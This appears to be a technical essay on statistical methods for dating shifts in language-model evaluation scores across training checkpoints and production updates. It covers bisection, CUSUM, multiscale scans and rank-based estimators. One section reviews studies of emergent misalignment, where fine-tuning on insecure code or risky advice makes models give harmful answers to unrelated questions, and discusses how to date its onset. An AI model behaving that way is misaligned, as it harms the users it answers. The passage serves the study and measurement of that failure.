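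The 2.3% for MMLU at 7B probably comes from a single odd checkpoint. Heineman and colleagues recomputed the standard deviation from random subsets of the 30 scores. For MMLU, almost no subset of five or ten gave a value within 20% of the standard deviation of all 30, and 83% of the subsets of five gave less than twice that standard deviation. One extreme score would produce this pattern, since a random subset of five misses any particular checkpoint 83% of the time. A least-squares estimator could easily date a change to a score like that near the end of a record.

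Adding questions reduced the noise at first, but on some benchmarks it helped little beyond about 1,000 questions. AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 machine-written questions, was noisier from checkpoint to checkpoint than a 300-question sample of ARC Easy. A smoother measurement can help more. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts the text of the correct answer. On a mathematics benchmark, this raised the ratio of the spread between models to the checkpoint noise from 1.9 to 88.6. But bits per byte may not reflect a change in the answers the model actually gives, which is a drawback for dating a shift.

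Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints is another remedy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs on 500 programming tasks. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. This does little to help locate a shift, because the estimator's running sum already averages over many checkpoints. Smoothing the scores first would also spread an abrupt drop over five checkpoints.

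### Why the standard theorems fit badly

The single-change model has a constant mean on each side of the break, but scores usually rise during training. Suppose the pass rate climbs by 0.01 points per checkpoint over 1,000 checkpoints and falls abruptly by 5 points after the 800th. The average of the first 800 scores then equals the average of the last 200, so the noise-free running sum is zero at the true date. It is furthest from zero at checkpoint 400, where there is no abrupt change. Least squares also gives the wrong date, near checkpoint 350. Using more prompts would reduce the noise in the scores, but the estimates would then cluster more tightly around the wrong date.

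The largest raw difference between segment means is an even less reliable guide. If a series rises steadily with no break, that difference is the same at every candidate date except for noise, so noise alone determines which date is chosen, and the noise is greatest near the ends of the series. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) used this unweighted difference in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, calling it CUSUM. They trained a model of Meta's OPT design on 100 million words and saved checkpoints at irregular intervals up to step 30,800. At each checkpoint, they measured how much less probability the model assigned to ungrammatical sentences than to grammatical ones, in 67 categories of 1,000 sentence pairs each.

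Many of the resulting dates lie near the ends of the record. About a dozen categories are dated to step 350, and several others to step 28,000 or 30,000. Manna and colleagues also used the software library ruptures. In the categories where the model ended up preferring the grammatical sentences, its dates all lie between steps 3,450 and 9,750. For several kinds of agreement between determiner and noun (*this book*, *these books*), the two methods gave steps 20,000 and 6,850. Ruptures was set to detect any change in distribution, so the two methods were not measuring quite the same thing. The paper's tables give one step per category and method, with no interval, but a gap of about 13,000 steps suggests a realistic interval would be wide.

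The noise also changes during training. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so late checkpoints differ less from one another than early ones. A long-run variance estimated from the last 30 checkpoints may therefore be too small for a change in the middle of the run.

### Bisection

Since any checkpoint can be tested at any time, the analyst need not test them all. Suppose the pass rate is 80% up to some checkpoint and 75% from then on, and the run has 1,000 checkpoints. Programmers looking for the edit that introduced a bug use the same kind of search:

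1. Collect 2,000 independent answers from the middle checkpoint.
2. If more than 77.5% pass, the shift comes later. Otherwise, it has already happened.
3. Repeat with the half that still contains the shift.

Ten rounds of halving can distinguish up to 1,024 gaps, which is enough for the 999 between neighbouring checkpoints. A round gives the wrong answer if sampling noise moves the score across the 77.5% cut-off. At a true rate of 75%, the standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25/2000}$, or 0.97 points, and the probability of an error is 0.49%. At a true rate of 80%, the probability is 0.26%. The probability of an error in any of the ten rounds is therefore at most about 5%, and a cut-off of 77.6% would lower this bound to 3.6%.

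The search uses 20,000 answers. If the analyst instead spread these over all 1,000 checkpoints and applied least squares, each score would be based on 20 answers, with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.16/20 = 0.008$. The 95% half-width would be $11\times0.008/0.0025$, or 35 checkpoints. To identify the exact checkpoint 95% of the time, least squares would need about 1,000 answers from every checkpoint, a million in total.

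The number of answers bisection needs also grows very slowly with the length of the record. A million checkpoints would take 20 rounds of about 2,400 answers each. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes this repeated testing as the naive solution and cites algorithms that need fewer samples in long records. Its model requires only that pass probabilities move in one direction along the record, not that their levels be known. When the levels are unknown, though, the search finds where the pass rate crosses a chosen threshold, which may not be where it changes abruptly.

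The 5% figure assumes that the analyst knows both levels, that there is a single lasting step, and that no checkpoint has variation of its own. The last assumption is the least likely to hold. If one checkpoint is 3 points worse than its neighbours, asking it more questions will only measure the misleading score more precisely. The next table assumes that such deviations are normally distributed and independent between checkpoints. Its middle columns give the highest probability that at least one of the ten rounds goes wrong.

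| Standard deviation specific to a checkpoint | Bisection, 2,000 answers a round | Bisection, unlimited answers | Least squares on all 1,000 checkpoints, unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 points | 10% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 1 point | 31% | 6% | 1.3% |
| 2 points | 75% | 67% | 23% |

Bisection can also make larger errors than least squares. When least squares misses in the last row, it is usually off by one or two checkpoints. A wrong choice in the first round of bisection excludes the half with the true date, so the search can end hundreds of checkpoints away. Testing the two checkpoints on either side of the final answer with fresh prompts would reveal most such errors, because their pass rates would not differ by 5 points.

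Combining bisection with least squares is safer. With a checkpoint-specific standard deviation of 1 point, the analyst could run five rounds of bisection, each testing five adjacent checkpoints with 400 answers per checkpoint. This would leave about 31 candidates, with less than a 5% chance that any round had kept the wrong half. The analyst would then collect 1,000 answers from each remaining checkpoint, and from a few beyond either end in case a block of five straddled the shift, and apply least squares. This would take about 50,000 answers in total and give a final half-width of about one checkpoint.

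### Abrupt changes in the output distribution

Bisection requires the analyst to know which score changed. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, looked for changes in whatever text the model produces. For each point between two checkpoints, their method pools the output distributions of the $L$ checkpoints before it and of the $L$ after it. A text $x$ with probability $P_{\text{b}}(x)$ under the first pool and $P_{\text{a}}(x)$ under the second comes from the first with probability $p(x) = P_{\text{b}}(x)/(P_{\text{b}}(x)+P_{\text{a}}(x))$, if both pools are equally likely beforehand. The distance between them is

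$$D = \tfrac12\,E_{\text{b}}\bigl[2p(x)-1\bigr] + \tfrac12\,E_{\text{a}}\bigl[1-2p(x)\bigr],$$

where the subscripts show which pool the text comes from. The distance is 0 if the pools are indistinguishable and 1 if every text reveals its origin. Peaks in $D$ mark candidate transitions. Unlike kernel distances, this one needs the probability of each text under each checkpoint, which is easy to compute from saved weights.

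Arnold and colleagues first tested the method on a case with a known answer. They asked an instruction-tuned Mistral model whether a number was larger than 42 and varied the number. The distance peaked at 42, as expected.

They then compared Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, about 140 in a full run. At each checkpoint they sampled 1,536 ten-token outputs for each of 20 web-text excerpts and seven very short prompts, such as "I" and "?". With $L=6$, the distance was large at the start of training and peaked again near step 80,000, around when the weights in one layer changed quickly. With $L=1$, the distance for the short prompts peaked clearly near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000.

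Each of these three sharp peaks came from a single odd checkpoint. The output changed severely at that checkpoint and returned almost to its earlier state at the next, so none of the peaks marks a lasting shift. Arnold and colleagues confirmed the return by comparing the checkpoints on either side. A functional CUSUM would give one such checkpoint little weight in a record of 140. The error bars in the plots show how much the distance varies between prompts, but do not give an interval for the position of a peak. Resampling the prompts and locating the peak each time would give a rough interval, but it would cover only the uncertainty due to the choice of prompts.

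A transition can also be visible in one measurement but not in another. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and found a transition in its vocabulary, from fragments to coherent words, that did not show in the training or validation loss.

### Transitions during harmful fine-tuning

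Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and several groups have tried to find when it begins. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and saved around eight checkpoints per run. They scored 720 completions from each model and looked for the latest checkpoint that was not significantly worse than a control model trained on secure code. In the seven runs that became misaligned, that checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36.

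The last safe step is the result of a test, not an estimate of the change point. If alignment starts to fall at step 8 but 720 completions are too few to show it before step 16, the rule dates the change too late. More completions would tend to move the date earlier for the same run. Schreiber and Goldstein give no uncertainty interval for the last safe step. The checkpoint spacing is also slightly unclear, since the paper describes a checkpoint every five steps but lists safe steps that are multiples of four.

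Schreiber and Goldstein compare their result with 2025 work by Arnold and Lörch, which divided the change during fine-tuning into behavioural phases. They report that alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour and degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A distance between whole output distributions could therefore peak well before the answers become harmful, so an analyst who wants to date the harm has to measure it directly.

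Changes in the weights are not a dependable substitute either. Turner and co-authors reported in 2025 that the direction of the weight updates turned sharply around the onset of misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, saving the added weights every five steps and comparing the direction of change before and after each step. A spike appeared near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the misalignment scores, and the later phases had no such spike. They measured behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint, with 400 answers each time, so they could not date the onset of misalignment closely. The onset may also be gradual. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment mostly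 rose smoothly as the training loss fell.

Even if a shift is dated exactly in one training run, it may occur at a different step in another. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, the last safe step for Qwen3-235B was 24 with one random seed and 12 with another, while for DeepSeek-V3.1 it was 8 both times. Testing one run's checkpoints more thoroughly narrows the interval for that run, but measuring how much the date varies between runs requires training again with other seeds.

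Repeated runs also help separate the trend from the quirks of single checkpoints. The average score at each step across many seeds estimates the trend, and each run's deviations from that average show how large the quirks are and how long they last. The shift should be dated in each run separately, because averaging two runs that drop at steps 12 and 24 would produce two half-sized drops, which neither run had.

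Such experiments are expensive, but some public data exist. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Dating a transition in all ten runs of one size would give the standard deviation of the dates to within about 24%, enough to tell whether the transition comes at nearly the same step in every run. Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1B models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores were noisier from checkpoint to checkpoint also varied more between runs, so the noise within a single run gives some indication of how much final scores might differ in another, although it does not measure how much the date of a shift would differ.

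## What if the shift is not a single clean step?

The single-change model assumes one abrupt shift between two constant levels. Providers also phase updates in over several days, withdraw them, or make several changes in a month, and a location estimator returns a single date in all of these cases. The earlier support assistant example can show what that date means, with 200 prompts an hour, independent noise with a variance of 8 squared percentage points, and a pass rate that falls from 80% to 75%.

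### A gradual rollout

Suppose the provider moves traffic to a new version at a steady rate between hours $a$ and $b$, so that the pass rate falls in a straight line. Each hour, the noise-free running sum changes by that hour's mean minus the overall mean, so it peaks when the falling mean crosses the overall mean. If $c = (a+b)/2$ is the midpoint of the rollout, the overall mean is $\mu + \delta(1-c/n)$. During the rollout, the mean at hour $k$ is $\mu + \delta(k-a)/(b-a)$. Setting the two equal gives

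$$k = a + (b-a)\Bigl(1-\frac{c}{n}\Bigr).$$

The plain CUSUM therefore returns a date inside the rollout, and the exact date depends on how much data follows the rollout. The next table shows the dates it returns on noise-free data for a rollout from hour 300 to hour 400.

| Length of the record | Plain CUSUM | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 400 hours | hour 313 | hour 335 |
| 500 hours | hour 330 | hour 347 |
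| 700 hours | hour 350 | hour 350 |
| 1,000 hours | hour 365 | hour 351 |

The date estimated by plain CUSUM keeps moving later for weeks after the rollout has ended. Least squares is steadier because it picks the hour at which the mean is halfway between the averages of the two segments. That hour is usually close to the midpoint of the rollout. Neither method returns the start of the rollout, which an operator would compare with a list of updates.

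The usual interval is also far too short. In the 500-hour record, the plug-in formula gives about 347 ± 5 hours, which excludes both ends of a rollout that lasted 100 hours. The true uncertainty is larger because a gradual change gives the running sum a rounded top instead of a sharp corner. At $j$ hours from its peak, the plain CUSUM has fallen by only $|\delta|j^2/(2L)$, where $L = b-a$, while the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt j$. After rescaling, the error follows Chernoff's distribution, the distribution of the maximiser of $W(v) - v^2$. About 95% of plain CUSUM dates fall within $(2L\sigma/|\delta|)^{2/3}$ hours of the noise-free peak. In this example, that distance is 23 hours.

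An analyst who suspects a rollout can fit the ramp by least squares, with $a$ and $b$ both unknown. If the two levels are known, the estimated start and end each have a standard deviation of about $2\sigma\sqrt L/|\delta|$, or 11 hours here, and the estimated midpoint has half that. The fit also helps show whether there was a rollout. In the 500-hour record, the ramp lowers the sum of squared residuals by about $21\sigma^2$ more than the best single step does, whereas an extra parameter typically lowers it by about $\sigma^2$ by chance. For a 20-hour rollout, the difference would be only about $5\sigma^2$, so the ramp would be hard to tell from a step.

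### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Real incidents can be much less orderly than a straight-line change. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is Anthropic's own account of three bugs that degraded some of Claude's answers. The first, a routing error, began on 5 August and initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The share rose after 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The other two bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August, and Anthropic released fixes between 2 and 18 September.

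Suppose, as before, that affected requests passed 60% of the time instead of 80%. The fault of 5 August would have lowered the hourly pass rate by 0.16 points. The 95% half-width for a lasting drop of that size is about 20 weeks, so nobody could have dated it from 200 prompts an hour. If the share of affected requests had stayed at its peak, the drop would have been 3.2 points, with a half-width of 9 hours. An estimator applied to the whole summer would probably have returned a date around the end of August, more than three weeks after the first fault began. That would be a reasonable date for when the service became noticeably worse, but it would point an investigator to the wrong software release.

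Routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. If a script sent all its prompts in one session, a 16% share could mean that 16% of the hourly runs scored about 60 while the others stayed near 80. The average would still fall by 3.2 points, but the variance of an hourly score would rise from 8 to about 62. Starting a new session for each prompt would spread the fault more evenly across the runs.

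The provider's dates are also inexact reference points. The developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic notice that dates a separate bug in some Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests to between 26 August and 5 September. On 12 September, Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second issue. Claude also runs on three kinds of hardware and reaches customers through three platforms, so two operators measuring the same model could have found different dates and both been correct.

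### Two steps that cancel

A temporary fault consists of two opposite steps. Suppose the pass rate falls by 5 points after hour $k_1$ and recovers after hour $k_2$. The noise-free running sum then has a peak at the fall and a trough at the recovery, with

$$|S_{k_1}| = |\delta|\,(k_2-k_1)\,\frac{k_1}{n}, \qquad |S_{k_2}| = |\delta|\,(k_2-k_1)\,\frac{n-k_2}{n}.$$

The plain CUSUM returns the time of the fall if the record contains more data before the fault than after it, and otherwise the time of the recovery. For a 24-hour fault in the middle of a 500-hour record, the CUSUM's height is the same at both times, so which one it returns depends on noise.

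Both heights are also small, at 57 points in this example, compared with 625 for a lasting drop at the same place. Noise alone gives the running sum a standard deviation of 32 there. The maximum-CUSUM statistic is 0.9 without noise, below the 1.36 needed to report a change. Yet the fault is obvious in a shorter stretch: the averages for the 24 hours before the fall and the 24 hours after it differ by six times the standard deviation of that difference.

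When the pass rate steps twice in the same direction, the plain CUSUM can return a date on which nothing changed. Suppose the rate is 80% in the first third of the record, 77.5% in the second and 75% in the last. The middle level equals the overall mean, so the running sum stays flat throughout the second third, and the plain CUSUM may return any date in it. Least squares avoids this because it gives more weight to positions nearer the ends of the record, so the largest values on the flat stretch lie at its two edges, which are the true dates. *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series* (Cai and Zhou, 2026) uses the least-squares weight for this reason.

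### Searching for several changes

Binary segmentation is the oldest common method for finding several changes. It tests the whole record for a change, splits it at the estimated date and repeats the procedure on each part until no test finds another change. It would probably miss the 24-hour fault, because the first test would find nothing and the search would stop.

Wild binary segmentation, which Fryzlewicz introduced in 2014, also computes the CUSUM on many randomly drawn intervals. Some of these are likely to contain only the fall or only the recovery. The narrowest-over-threshold method of Baranowski, Chen and Fryzlewicz then takes the shortest interval with a significant CUSUM, because a short interval is less likely to contain two changes. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* combines the two ideas for long lists of metrics and adds a separation rule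 to avoid reporting the same change twice.

Kutta, Dette and Wang (2025), in *Multiscale Change Point Detection for Functional Time Series*, scan a record of curves with windows of every length. For a candidate date $k$ and a window of $h$ measurements on each side, they compute

$$\frac{\bigl\|\sum_{i=k-h+1}^{k}X_i - \sum_{i=k+1}^{k+h}X_i\bigr\|}{\sqrt n\,\rho(h/n)}.$$

The weight $\rho$ stops long windows from dominating. A strong weight makes short-lived changes easier to find but requires noise with lighter tails. The search has three steps:

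1. Go through the windows from shortest to longest until the statistic exceeds a threshold.
2. Move the centre to the largest nearby value, and report the interval that the two windows cover.
3. Discard every window that overlaps this interval, and continue with the rest.

In long records, the probability that every reported interval contains at least one change is at least $1-\alpha$. Kutta and colleagues call this weak localization. Strong localization also means that each change lies in its own interval, and this holds with probability tending to 1 if the changes are large enough and far enough apart. For breaks of fixed size and a logarithmic weight, the required gap between changes grows only like a power of $\log n$. Earlier methods for functional data required gaps longer than the order of $n^{7/8}$, or a fixed share of the record.

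The scan's drawback is a longer interval. With a threshold of four standard deviations, it needs about ten hours on each side of a 5-point drop, so the interval is about 20 hours long, compared with 7 hours for the plug-in interval for a single change.

In the paper's simulations with dependent noise, weak localization held in at least 99.9% of 1,000 runs in nearly every setting. Isolating all the changes required much more data. With five changes in the record, the method did so in 0.1% of runs with 100 curves, 26% with 200 and 96% with 300. With independent noise, it succeeded in 62% of runs with 200 curves. The dependence was mild, since at most a twelfth of the previous innovation carried over into the next curve, so these results provide little evidence about strongly correlated scores.

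Cai and Zhou return to binary segmentation and call their method BARBS. It allows the variance and correlation of the noise to change over time, provided that the dependence fades quickly. At each stage it does the following:

1. Compute the maximum of the plain CUSUM on the current stretch.
2. Simulate a threshold by multiplying differences between adjacent short blocks by random normal numbers. A noisy part of the record then contributes more to the simulated sums, just as it does to the real ones.
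3. Test at a level proportional to the length of the stretch, so that one covering a fifth of the record receives a fifth of the overall $\alpha$.
4. If the test finds a change, date it with the least-squares weight and split the stretch there.

The levels work because a correct search can produce a false change only on a stretch between two true ones. These stretches don't overlap, so their levels add up to at most $\alpha$. In long records, BARBS finds the right number of changes, with every estimated date close to the true one, with probability at least about $1-\alpha$. A second pass re-estimates each date from the data between the two neighbouring dates. For breaks of fixed size, the error in each refined date stays bounded as the record grows, as with a single change.

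The theorem requires the gaps between changes to be of larger order than $n^{0.9}$, a far stricter condition than the one for the multiscale scan. In Cai and Zhou's own application to 489 months of US inflation, BARBS reported seven changes, three of them in April, July and December 2008. These dates fit the brief surge in prices and the recession that followed, but the gaps of three and five months are well short of what the theorem requires, so its guarantee offers little support for them.

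### Level shifts that look like correlation

Changes are harder to tell from noise when there may be several of them. Suppose a provider switches back and forth between two configurations whose pass rates differ by 5 points, with probability $q$ of switching in any hour. Apart from sampling noise, scores $h$ hours apart have autocorrelation $(1-2q)^h$, the same as AR(1) noise with $\rho = 1-2q$. One switch every ten hours on average gives $\rho = 0.8$. An analyst who looks only at autocorrelations cannot tell this series from one with no changes.

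Cho and Fryzlewicz (2020), in *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence*, estimate the shifts and the correlation together. They first use a wild search to rank candidate dates by the size of their CUSUMs. Real shifts tend to produce much larger values than correlated noise does, so they consider only models that end at a large gap in this ranking. For each model, they regress every score on the $r$ scores before it and on a separate level for each segment, then compute

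$$\frac n2\log\frac{\text{sum of squared residuals}}{n} + (\text{number of changes} + r)\,\xi_n,$$

where $\xi_n$ is a penalty for each extra parameter.

Cho and Fryzlewicz keep the autoregressive coefficients from the model with changes and check how much worse the fit becomes when they remove only the shifts. Re-estimating the coefficients without the shifts would inflate them and make the model without changes fit deceptively well, so comparing the two models' values of this criterion directly would often give the wrong answer.

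In tests on records of 2,000 measurements with AR(1) noise at $\rho = 0.9$, the method detected no changes in any of the 1,000 records that had none. DepSMUCE falsely detected changes in 94% of these records, and DeCAFS did so in more than half, even though it assumes AR(1) noise. But the method's strictness about false detections also made it miss real shifts. When the records contained 15 shifts of two to four standard deviations, it found the right number in only 32% of cases and too few in 50%.

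### Changing noise, cycles and trends

A change in the noise can also produce false dates. Cai and Zhou simulated records of 500 measurements, each with one real change. The noise was autocorrelated and skewed, and its spread varied over time and jumped sixfold halfway through. On average, PELT returned 117 changes per record, wild binary segmentation returned 17, and BARBS returned 1.5. BARBS found the real change without any false ones in only 58% of records.

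They also compared three kinds of 95% interval around the same estimated dates, for breaks of two standard deviations. Their own interval uses the long-run variance near the change. A second uses one long-run variance for the whole record, and the third uses the ordinary variance, which ignores correlation. Each table cell gives the coverage and the average interval length in measurements.

| Noise | Local long-run variance | Overall long-run variance | Ordinary variance |
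|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95%, 7.9 | 94%, 7.6 | 96%, 8.0 |
| AR(1), $\rho = 1/3$ | 95%, 20.0 | 93%, 18.1 | 81%, 8.1 |
| Spread falls tenfold well before the change | 100%, 1.8 | 99.6%, 7.3 | 100%, 8.0 |
| Spread rises sixfold at the change itself | 75%, 6.6 | 96%, 34.6 | 95%, 22.9 |

The last row is the worrying one for model monitoring because the theory behind the local interval assumes that the noise stays the same across the change, and an update can alter both the mean and the noise. A fall from 80% to 75% changes the variance only slightly, but sticky routing could raise it more than sevenfold. An operator can compare the residuals before and after the estimated date, and use the longer interval if they differ greatly.

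A cycle with an amplitude of $A$ points and a period of $P$ hours moves the running sum by at most about $AP/\pi$, however long the record is. A daily cycle of 1 point moves it by up to 8 points, which is small compared with the noise in a 500-hour record, but a weekly cycle of 1 point can move it by 53. If the score drops by 5 points after 300 of 500 hours, the running sum rises by 2 points an hour before the change, so without noise it still peaks at the true date as long as the cycle's amplitude is below 2 points. If the drop is only 1 point, a cycle of 1 point can shift the estimated date by several hours.

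Daily cycles affect methods with short windows more. A scan with 12 hours on each side compares day with night, so every morning and evening becomes a candidate change point. The daily cycle should be removed from the scores before such a scan.

A trend after the change also removes the coverage guarantee of conformal sets. If the pass rate drops and then recovers slowly, the later scores are no longer exchangeable, even if the noise is independent. In a long record, the method may reject every date and return an empty set.

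### Outages and other outliers

If an outage turned the third of the ten daily pass rates used earlier (80, 82, 79, 81, 80, 81, 74, 76, 75 and 72) into 0, the overall mean would fall to 70.1. The running sum would be furthest from zero on day 3, at −48.3, so the plain CUSUM would date the change to the outage instead of to day 6.

Gerstenberger avoids this by using only the order of the scores. The estimator compares every score up to a candidate date with every score after it and picks the date that maximises the absolute value of

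$$W_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbf 1\{X_i\le X_j\} - \tfrac12\Bigr).$$

In the original record, all 24 pairs across day 6 show a fall, so $W_6 = -12$. With the outage, four of these pairs show a rise, so $W_6 = -8$. The absolute value of $W$ is no higher than 5.5 on any other day, so the estimated date stays at day 6. A score of 40 on day 3 would give the same result as a score of 0.

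The error in the rank-based date is $O_p(1/\delta^2)$, the same rate as the plain CUSUM. The theorem covers a broad class of short-range dependent noise, including heavy-tailed noise with infinite variance, as long as its mean exists. It gives no limiting distribution, so a confidence interval for the date requires another method, such as a block bootstrap.

In simulations with AR(1) noise at $\rho = 0.4$ and normal shocks, the rank-based estimator was almost as accurate as the plain CUSUM. The standard deviation of the estimated date was about 10 measurements for both. When Gerstenberger multiplied four of 200 measurements by 50, it rose to 30 for the plain CUSUM and 12 for the rank-based estimator.

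The theorem assumes a continuous distribution, but pass rates from 200 prompts are multiples of half a percentage point, so they often tie. Counting a tie as one half keeps ties from looking like rises.

### Which metrics changed, and when

An operator may track dozens of metrics, and an update may affect only some of them. Averaging the metrics before looking for a change can hide it, because rises in some cancel falls in others. Tang, Zhuang and Zhou therefore compute a CUSUM for each series and square it before averaging (*Change-Point Detection for Heterogeneous High-Dimensional Functional Time Series*, 2026).

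Bücher and Decker (2026), in *Simultaneous Change-Point Inference for High-Dimensional Functional Time Series*, go further and identify the series that changed, with a date for each. Every series may consist of curves or single numbers, and each has at most one change. The method has four steps:

1. Find the largest CUSUM norm in each series and the date at which it occurs.
2. Remove the estimated step from each series, along with the measurements close to it.
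3. Multiply blocks of the remaining noise by random normal numbers, using the same number for all series in a given block. This preserves both the correlation over time and the correlation between series.
4. Record the largest CUSUM over all series in each repetition, and use the 95% point of these maxima as a common threshold.

In long records, the probability of wrongly reporting a change in one or more unchanged series is at most about 5%, however many of the others changed. A second version removes the series already identified as changed and recalculates the threshold for the rest, which finds more changes while keeping the same error limit.

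The theorem for the dates assumes linear-process noise. With probability at least $1-\eta$, all the date errors stay below their bounds at once. If $s$ series changed, each bound is proportional to $\log(es/\eta)$, so at 95% confidence, going from one changed series to 20 makes the bound only 1.75 times as large. The theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality.

The simulations used 200 or 400 series of 200 curves each. The rate of false reports never exceeded 5.9% and fell to about 1.5% when the series shared much of their noise. The experiments measured which series the method identified, but not how accurate the dates were.

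Bücher and Decker also analysed a century of daily river flow at 27 European stations. They found changes at three, one on the Aare in 1950 and two on the Rhine in 1962 and 1963. Separate tests with a standard correction for multiple testing found none. The Aare date matches the completion of an upstream dam, though they noticed the match only after estimating the date.

Splitting the prompts into categories can make the estimated date more or less precise. Suppose the 200 prompts form ten equal categories, so each category's score has ten times the variance of the overall pass rate. If all of a 5-point overall drop comes from one category, that category falls by 50 points, and the half-width shrinks from 3.5 hours to about 20 minutes. If every category falls by 5 points, the date estimated from any one category has a half-width of 35 hours. Separate dates would be most useful to the company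 with edits at 9:00 and 15:00 if both edits had an effect, because a sharp fall in one category at 9:00 and in another at 15:00 would look like a single gradual decline in the overall pass rate.
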